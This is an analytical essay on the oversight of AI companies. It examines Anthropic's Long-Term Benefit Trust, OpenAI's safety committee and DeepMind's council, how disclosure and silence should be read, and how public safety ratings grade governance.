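Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that governments had to write and enforce rules for AI companies. They thought profit would put too much pressure on any internal oversight body, even one with better rules. They had joined OpenAI's board believing that its unusual structure might work. If self-government failed there, they reasoned, the public shouldn't rely on it at companies with weaker arrangements. They also recognized that badly designed regulation could burden small companies and hold back competition.

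Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley, rejected their account of OpenAI in the same magazine and cited the outside review of Altman's dismissal. One company's crisis can't prove that every internal body will fail, and Toner and McCauley's board made mistakes that a better-prepared board could avoid. But the former directors' conclusion doesn't depend on who was right about Altman. If a safety check works only when part-time directors handle a public crisis skillfully, the public has good reason to want another check.

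Internal bodies are useful mainly because of their speed and access. Legislatures take years to pass a law, while a company may have a week to decide whether to release a model that regulators have never seen. A committee with the test results can ask for another experiment that afternoon. Where the law doesn't require a company to delay a dangerous release, an internal body may be the only one that can require it.

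Companies can misuse this argument by presenting their committees as a reason not to pass laws. Internal committees and legal oversight can work together, as they do in banking. Banks have boards, risk committees and auditors, and American regulators can still examine the banks' records and remove directors for serious misconduct. The regulators rely on the internal checks for daily work and step in when those checks fail.

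Law could also strengthen the overseers. Toner's main complaint was that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented events and the company's safety processes. The directors' only strong response was to dismiss him. If misleading a safety oversight body had carried a legal penalty, they could have taken their evidence to a regulator without putting the whole company at risk. A law could also require a company to notify the regulator when a member of such a body resigned over safety, so that the member's warning was not lost.

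### What the overseers publish

The public can't sue or vote, so it depends on disclosure. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public". Until Anthropic filed its prospectus, outsiders could not read the trust agreement, and loops noted that the Trust had no duty to make public filings about it.

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and the company has to publish the report only if its certificate says so. Anthropic plans to publish a report every year, which is more than the law requires.

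Anthropic organized its 2026 Public Benefit Report around five goals:

- solving the technical problems of AI safety
- making safe development a universal practice backed by law
- strengthening democracy and global stability
- expanding prosperity
- sharing AI's benefits widely

These goals describe what the company hopes to do for the world, and none of them concerns whether the Trust is doing its job. The report will cover that only if the trustees discuss it in their closing commentary.

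The commentary helps hold the trustees to account only where it reports decisions, disagreements or evidence. Readers would learn almost nothing from praise for the company's mission, since a passive trustee could write it as easily as an active one. For 2026, the decisions would include the choice of Narasimhan, the search for Kreps's successor, and any request for an outside review of a Risk Report. A reader should also look for the date when Cuéllar began discussing a job with Anthropic, and whether he took part in the Trust's decisions after that.

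Disagreements are harder to publish, because trustees may speak less freely if they expect to be quoted. They could describe the subject and result of a disagreement without naming anyone. For example, they could disclose that they asked for a narrower release of Mythos than management proposed, or that they supported management's plan from the start. They could also state whether they objected to the founders' special share, which changed the balance of power around the Trust.

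Evidence would let readers check the trustees' conclusions. If the trustees wrote that Anthropic had kept them well informed, they could add how many briefings they received, how many of their requests the company refused, and how long the company took to tell them that the biological weapon filters had not been running. An outside auditor could confirm these figures without publishing the confidential material behind them.

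The trustees should control the text. Anthropic could check it for trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but if the company asked for other cuts, the trustees should have the right to publish it separately. OpenAI's safety committee could publish a statement on the same terms and send the uncut version to both attorneys general.

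## Judging claims about governance that outsiders cannot inspect

A commentary from the trustees can help readers judge what an oversight body has done, but readers also need to know what the body's rules allow. A company starts to gain trust when it announces a safeguard, even if it withholds the terms that determine whether the safeguard works. Anthropic publicly described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 but did not publish the agreement that governs it until October 2026. For those three years, customers, recruits and legislators had to decide how much credit to give the company for an agreement they could not read.

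A single hidden clause can make a company's published safeguards ineffective. Suppose a company announces that a council of five admired scientists must approve each release, but a private agreement lets the chief executive suspend the council for 30 days at a time. The chief executive could then go ahead with a release the council opposes, even though the announcement was accurate.

### The argument that the Trust might be powerless

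Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, published the best-known version of this complaint in May 2024. His argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic points to the Trust as a reason to expect that it will put safety and shared benefits ahead of profit.
2. The Trust can have that effect only if it can do things that stockholders dislike.
3. By Anthropic's own account, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The company had not published the size of that supermajority, so the public facts were consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers as soon as it displeased investors.
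4. Anthropic could have published the percentage at almost no cost.
5. A company with strong terms would have done so, and its silence therefore suggests that the terms are weak.

The first three steps support the conclusion that the public had no good reason to believe Anthropic's Trust was powerful. The last two support the stronger conclusion that the Trust was probably weak. A reader can accept the first conclusion and reject the second, and most replies to Stein-Perlman affect only the second.

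He objected only to the secrecy, and thought other groups might reasonably hold some power over the Trust in case the trustees did something illegitimate. In the LessWrong version of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he limited his worry to the text of the agreement, which might leave the trustees with no real power. He was not addressing the separate risk that trustees with good terms might still fail in practice because they would have to oppose people with enormous sums at stake.

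### Reasons a company might give for secrecy

A company may have promised its investors to keep their agreements confidential. That is a good reason to withhold prices and revenue targets, and Anthropic blacked out many such figures when it filed its commercial contracts, according to Rijo. It is a poor reason to withhold the override threshold, because Anthropic had put a threshold for changing the Trust's rights in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware sells copies of certificates to anyone who asks, and one buyer paid $60 for a later version.

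Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and expected to revise it. A company in that position might fear that critics will treat every revision as a broken promise. It could avoid much of that criticism by publishing dated versions, as the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board does. The Oversight Board (2023) released an amendment that identifies each deleted or replaced clause, including the change of name from Facebook to Meta Platforms, and attaches the complete updated text. The Oversight Board (2026) later published the December 2025 version. Outside critics can also improve an experiment, since they may notice a fault before it causes trouble.

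**The value of partial disclosure.** Anthropic volunteered that stockholders could override the Trust, which a company trying to mislead the public would have left out. And if critics are harsher on a company that reveals half its terms than on one that reveals nothing, companies will learn to reveal nothing. These are good replies to anyone who accuses Anthropic of deception. But an evaluator can still give credit for each published term while withholding it for claims that depend on unpublished ones.

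A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the AI Lab Watch post rejected a more general defense, that companies deserve the benefit of the doubt because good governance is hard to prove from outside. In the commenter's experience few boards are very effective, so evaluators should expect mediocrity until they see a lot of evidence otherwise, and should not lower their standards to seem fair to the company. The commenter is right about the standard of proof, but the starting expectation is more debatable. Anthropic hired experienced lawyers to design an unusually independent body, and several people with reputations to lose agreed to serve on it, presumably after reading the agreement.

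Stein-Perlman also suggested that Anthropic could have let an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion of it. That compromise would meet most of these objections.

### How the Trust's terms became public

Outsiders supplied much of the information before the share sale. They bought certificates from Delaware, compared versions and posted copies. Reuters journalists saw a draft of the prospectus about a month before it was published, according to a Reuters report that Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

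| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic describes the Trust, its growing share of board seats and the override |
| October 28, 2023 | Morley and colleagues explain the ways to amend the Trust and who can enforce its agreement |
| May 29, 2024 | Anthropic names the first director elected by the Trust |
| June 12, 2024 | AI Lab Watch reports the voting thresholds in the certificate |
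| February 13, 2026 | Willison points readers to online copies of the certificates from 2021 to 2024 |
| April 14, 2026 | Anthropic announces the fourth director elected by the Trust |
| September 28, 2026 | Reuters reveals the founders' planned 50.1% of the general vote |
| October 7, 2026 | loops describes the certificate as amended in September, and notes that the trust and voting agreements are still unpublished |
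| October 26, 2026 | Anthropic files its prospectus, with the trust agreement and the founders' agreement attached |
| November 2026 | The final prospectus gives the rules for appointing trustees and the length of their terms |

The April date comes from an Anthropic post that Popular AI reproduced. Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May, so directors elected by the Trust held a majority for less than seven weeks after that announcement.

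The trust agreement is therefore public. The voting agreement, a separate contract to which the Trust was apparently a party, does not seem to be public. Rijo's account of the October exhibits mentions an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement but no voting agreement. Such contracts usually end when a company goes public, and this one may have ended. If it is still in force, it could limit whom the Trust may appoint, and an evaluator should ask Anthropic for a yes or no answer on whether it does.

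The share sale also makes the agreement's publication weaker evidence that the trust is strong. A company that sells stock to the public has to explain who controls it, so a company with a weak trust would also have had to disclose a great deal. Anthropic deserves credit for whatever the agreement contains, but little extra for publishing it at that point.

### How the early suspicions fared

| Suspicion in 2024 | Later evidence | Result |
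|---|---|---|
| A few large investors could easily override the Trust | The thresholds in the certificate were high and required most directors to agree; Amazon and Google now hold non-voting stock | Mostly wrong |
| Stockholders could use their right to enforce the agreement to control the trustees | Outside stockholders need 10% of the votes for a year; the company and the founders do not | Wrong about investors, partly right about insiders |
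| The Trust had not elected its first director on time | Its first director arrived about eight months late, and the next two took longer | Right about the delay |
| Unseen documents contained other limits | They did, including one on the Trust's fourth seat | Right |
| Anthropic kept the terms secret because they were weak | The terms were mixed, and nobody has published the company's reasons | Unproven |

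The table compares suspicions from 2024 with an agreement filed in 2026. Anthropic could have strengthened or weakened the agreement in between, so a good result now doesn't show that the Trust was strong when Stein-Perlman wrote. A commitment to announce any changes, which he had requested from the company, would have removed this doubt.

Even so, he seems to have been mistaken in his main fear, that anyone who read the agreement would see at once that the Trust had no real power. Mowshowitz, for example, expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

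The suspicion about unseen documents was better supported. loops noted that earlier certificates required either 61% of the directors or the director chosen by preferred stockholders to approve certain matters, and that a secret agreement listed those matters. A bare majority is 60% of a five-member board and 57% of a seven-member board, so if the rule counted all directors, a bare majority elected by the Trust could not have approved those matters without at least one other director. A reader of the certificate could see the percentage but not what it applied to. The September 2026 version no longer had the rule.

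Nobody in 2024 seems to have predicted the override that Mowshowitz found in the prospectus, which the founders and employees hold jointly. Critics had focused on outside investors because those were the people Anthropic had mentioned. A company that releases only some of its terms also influences where critics look.

Secrecy can also make a body seem stronger than it is. Shortly before the filing, the Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz described the Trust as able to block important decisions. Directors elected by the Trust can vote against management, but the trustees themselves have no veto, and many readers must have thought they did.

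### What silence proves

Economists have studied the fifth step of Stein-Perlman's argument for decades. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller with good news will disclose it, so buyers can infer bad news from silence.

Suppose four companies have oversight bodies whose true quality, on a scale of 100, is 80, 60, 40 and 20. If none of them publishes its rules, the public assumes that each scores the average, 50. The best company gains by publishing, because the public's estimate of its body rises from 50 to 80. The remaining three then average 40, so the company with 60 publishes as well. The last two average 30, so the company with 40 also publishes. Only the company with 20 stays silent, so everyone knows that its body is the worst.

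The result depends on several conditions that may not hold for AI companies. Publishing has to place little burden on the company, and outsiders have to be able to check what it publishes. The public must also know that the company has something to disclose, and a company whose lawyers are still negotiating the terms may not have a final text.

Readers also have to be suspicious when a company withholds information, and people often are not suspicious enough. In laboratory games that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reported in 2021, one player knew a number and could reveal it to another. Players who knew the number tended to hide it when it was low, and players who were told nothing guessed too high on average. A company whose trust has weak rules can benefit from the same mistake. If journalists call the trust a strong safeguard without having read its rules, the company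 has little reason to publish them.

Whether terms are good news also depends on the audience. Terms that protect trustees from investors will reassure the public but may worry prospective shareholders, so a company might keep quiet about strong terms while it raises money. This motive is more plausible for hiding the terms from smaller investors and the press, since large investors have lawyers who read the documents before the investment is made.

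#### A worked example

These conditions make silence weaker evidence than the 1981 result suggests, but it is still evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an evaluator initially thinks a company's terms are equally likely to be strong or weak. Companies publish strong terms 60% of the time and weak terms 10% of the time. This company has published nothing.

Out of 200 such companies, 100 have strong terms, and 40 of those stay silent. The other 100 have weak terms, and 90 of those stay silent. Of the 130 silent companies, 40 have strong terms, so silence lowers the chance that this company's terms are strong from 50% to about 31%. That justifies real doubt but doesn't prove that the terms are weak.

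A legal reason for secrecy weakens the inference, because it keeps companies with strong terms quiet too. The table shows how much.

| Situation | Strong terms published | Weak terms published | Chance that a silent company's terms are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal obstacle | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| A legal obstacle in half of all cases, whatever the terms | 30% | 5% | 42% |
| A legal obstacle in every case | 0% | 0% | 50% |
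| No legal obstacle, but the evaluator starts at 20% | 60% | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, silence does not change the evaluator's starting estimate. The last row applies the commenter's advice to expect mediocre governance. The starting estimate affects the result there more than the silence does, so an evaluator should state that estimate.

The calculation also assumes that the obstacle is unrelated to the quality of the terms. But companies write their own confidentiality clauses, and a company with embarrassing terms has more reason to want one. If 20% of companies with strong terms and 80% of companies with weak terms signed such a clause, learning that a company is bound by confidentiality would lower the chance of strong terms from 50% to 20%, which is worse than unexplained silence. An obstacle imposed by a court or regulator is a much better excuse than one the company agreed to.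 The evaluator should also ask whether the clause covers the particular fact, since a duty to hide an investor's purchase price doesn't prevent anyone from publishing the number of trustees.

Anthropic did not disclose the percentages in its certificate, and AI Lab Watch suspected that they would look bad. When Stein-Perlman obtained them, he found nothing disastrous and wrote that "absence of badness is a small positive update". One case can't confirm the invented numbers, but it shows that a company can stay silent and still have respectable terms.

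### Four levels of evidence

An evaluator who has to give a grade can sort claims by the evidence behind them.

| Level | What outsiders have | What the claim earns |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The company's own description | Almost nothing beyond the evaluator's starting estimate |
| Documented | The binding words that create the power | Credit for the power, unless an unseen term removes it |
| Open to outside inspection | Every term that could defeat the claim, or a published opinion from an independent reader of those terms | Full credit for power on paper |
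| Used with visible effect | Inspectable terms and a decision that changed as a result | Credit for power in practice |

The grade belongs to a claim rather than to a whole body, because the same trust may have a well-documented right to elect directors and an undocumented influence on releases. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. List whatever could make it false, such as an override, a missing member or a second contract.
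3. Find the best evidence on each item. The weakest evidence on an important item sets the grade.
4. Record evidence of use separately if the claim has not reached the third level, since overseers sometimes use a power whose terms are still secret.

#### Anthropic's Trust

The claim that the Trust can elect a majority of Anthropic's directors was an undocumented assertion in 2023. In June 2024, outsiders could read the certificate that documented it, and the October 2026 filing let them inspect most of the remaining terms.

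The old voting agreement is the exception. If it still restricts the Trust's choices, the claim stays at the second level until Anthropic publishes the agreement. If it has ended, the claim reaches the highest level, because the Trust has elected four directors who took their seats and briefly formed a majority. A one-line statement from Anthropic that the agreement has ended could therefore raise the claim by two levels.

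The highest grade would apply only to that narrow claim. The broader claim that the Trust makes Anthropic more careful with its models rests on the single report about the Mythos release.

#### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The claim that the committee can halt a model's release is documented. OpenAI's signed, public memorandum with California's attorney general states this power. The memorandum is a better source than a company policy because OpenAI made the commitment to a public official.

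Outsiders can't yet fully inspect this arrangement because the 2024 board resolution and the contract on the approval right are unpublished. Either could include a deadline or an exception that makes a halt much harder. California's attorney general can read the contract, which should deter the worst clauses, but a private reading doesn't give the public an opinion to rely on.

The evidence of use is stronger than the grade suggests, because the committee's chair has testified to two formal requests for delay. The top level would also require a public account of what those requests changed.

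#### Google DeepMind's AGI Futures Council

Google says the council advises Alphabet's board and Google's management on long-term risks. This claim is an assertion because it rests on Google's own description. A published charter would raise it to the second level. For it to reach the top level, Google would also have to describe one of the council's recommendations and what management did in response.

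The low grade doesn't show that the council is idle. Google's claim is also modest, since the council only advises, so an exaggeration would do less harm than a false claim that a committee can stop a launch.

| Claim | Grade in December 2026 | Cheapest way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust can elect most of Anthropic's board | Used with visible effect, if the old voting agreement has ended; otherwise documented | State whether that agreement is still in force |
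| OpenAI's committee can halt a release | Documented, with testimony that it has requested delays | Publish the contract and the 2024 resolution |
| DeepMind's council advises on long-term risks | Asserted | Publish its charter and members |

This system measures how well outsiders can verify a claim, so it should not be the only basis for comparing companies. A documented power to halt a release may protect the public better than an advisory panel with a perfect disclosure record. A company could also stage an intervention to reach the top level, perhaps by delaying a minor release for two days and publicizing the delay. The top level therefore requires that a decision changed, and an evaluator should ask what would have happened without the body.

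### What public ratings reward

Most people will never read a trust agreement and will rely on a rating instead. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The institute collects evidence from public documents and a questionnaire sent to companies. A panel of independent experts then grades each company in six areas, including governance and accountability.

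In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received an A- in that area, far above its overall grade of C+. OpenAI received a C- and Google DeepMind a D. The institute attributed Anthropic's lead partly to its status as a public benefit corporation. The trust agreement was then unpublished, and the Trust had chosen only two of the company's five directors. So on structure, the panel was giving credit for formal arrangements. Under the four levels, the Trust's right to a board majority would have rated "documented" at best.

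The same area covers whistleblowing, where the index comes closer to measuring use. The questions cover whether a company has published its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who raised concerns. Because the last question is about conduct, it can distinguish a company that has an excellent policy from one that follows its policy, which a question about legal structure can't do.

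The December 2025 edition kept the same six areas, and Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+. The institute updates the index often, and the reasons behind the governance grade are worth checking in any newer edition. Grades issued before Anthropic published its trust agreement in October 2026 could not have reflected it, but later ones should, along with the founders' new voting power.

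SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how companies manage risk, mainly from their published safety frameworks. It gives credit for arrangements such as board oversight and internal audit. That is a fair test of whether a company has made a clear commitment, but a company could improve its score by clearly describing in its framework a committee that never meets.

Averaging can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a rating has ten questions about an oversight body, and a company gives excellent answers to nine but won't say who can dissolve the body. An average would give it 90%, but if the chief executive can dissolve the body at will, the arrangement has almost no value. Raters could avoid this by capping the governance grade until the company answers a few essential questions, including who can override the body and whether all its seats are filled.

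A rating could also report power, openness and use as separate grades. Anthropic's Trust would show considerable power over the board, much better openness since October 2026, and a short record of use. OpenAI's committee would show strong power over releases but less openness. Someone choosing between the two designs needs to see that difference, which a single letter grade would hide.

### What a company could publish cheaply

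In her foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei wrote of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Companies can apply the same standard to their oversight bodies without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker:

- **Thresholds.** The company can state who has to agree before anyone overrules, changes or dissolves the body, with the percentages and the groups that vote. It should publish each amendment with its date, as the Oversight Board's trust does.
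- **Membership.** A single page could list every member, the start and end of each term, and how long any seat has been empty. Anthropic has improved here since 2024 by announcing new trustees and some departures.
- **Notice rights.** The public should know which events the company must report to the body and how far in advance.
- **Meeting counts.** The company can publish how often the body met, how many members attended, and how often it met without executives in the room. These figures don't prove that the members asked good questions, but a committee that met once in a year with six major releases could not have reviewed them properly.
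- **Interventions, after a delay.** Six months after a release, the body could disclose whether it asked for more tests, a narrower launch or a postponement, and what the company did. By then the information has little commercial value.

A few of these facts need care. If a company releases only two models in a year, even a count of interventions may reveal which model was involved, and employees may guess who objected. The delay removes most of this risk, and the company could also publish two years' figures together.

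Because these items are so easy to disclose, evaluators can infer more from a company's silence about them than from its silence about a full contract. Suppose companies with active oversight bodies publish their meeting counts 90% of the time when asked, and companies with inactive ones do so 30% of the time. If an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the body is active, a refusal would lower that chance to about 13%. Evaluators should therefore ask for the meeting count before they argue about the trust agreement.
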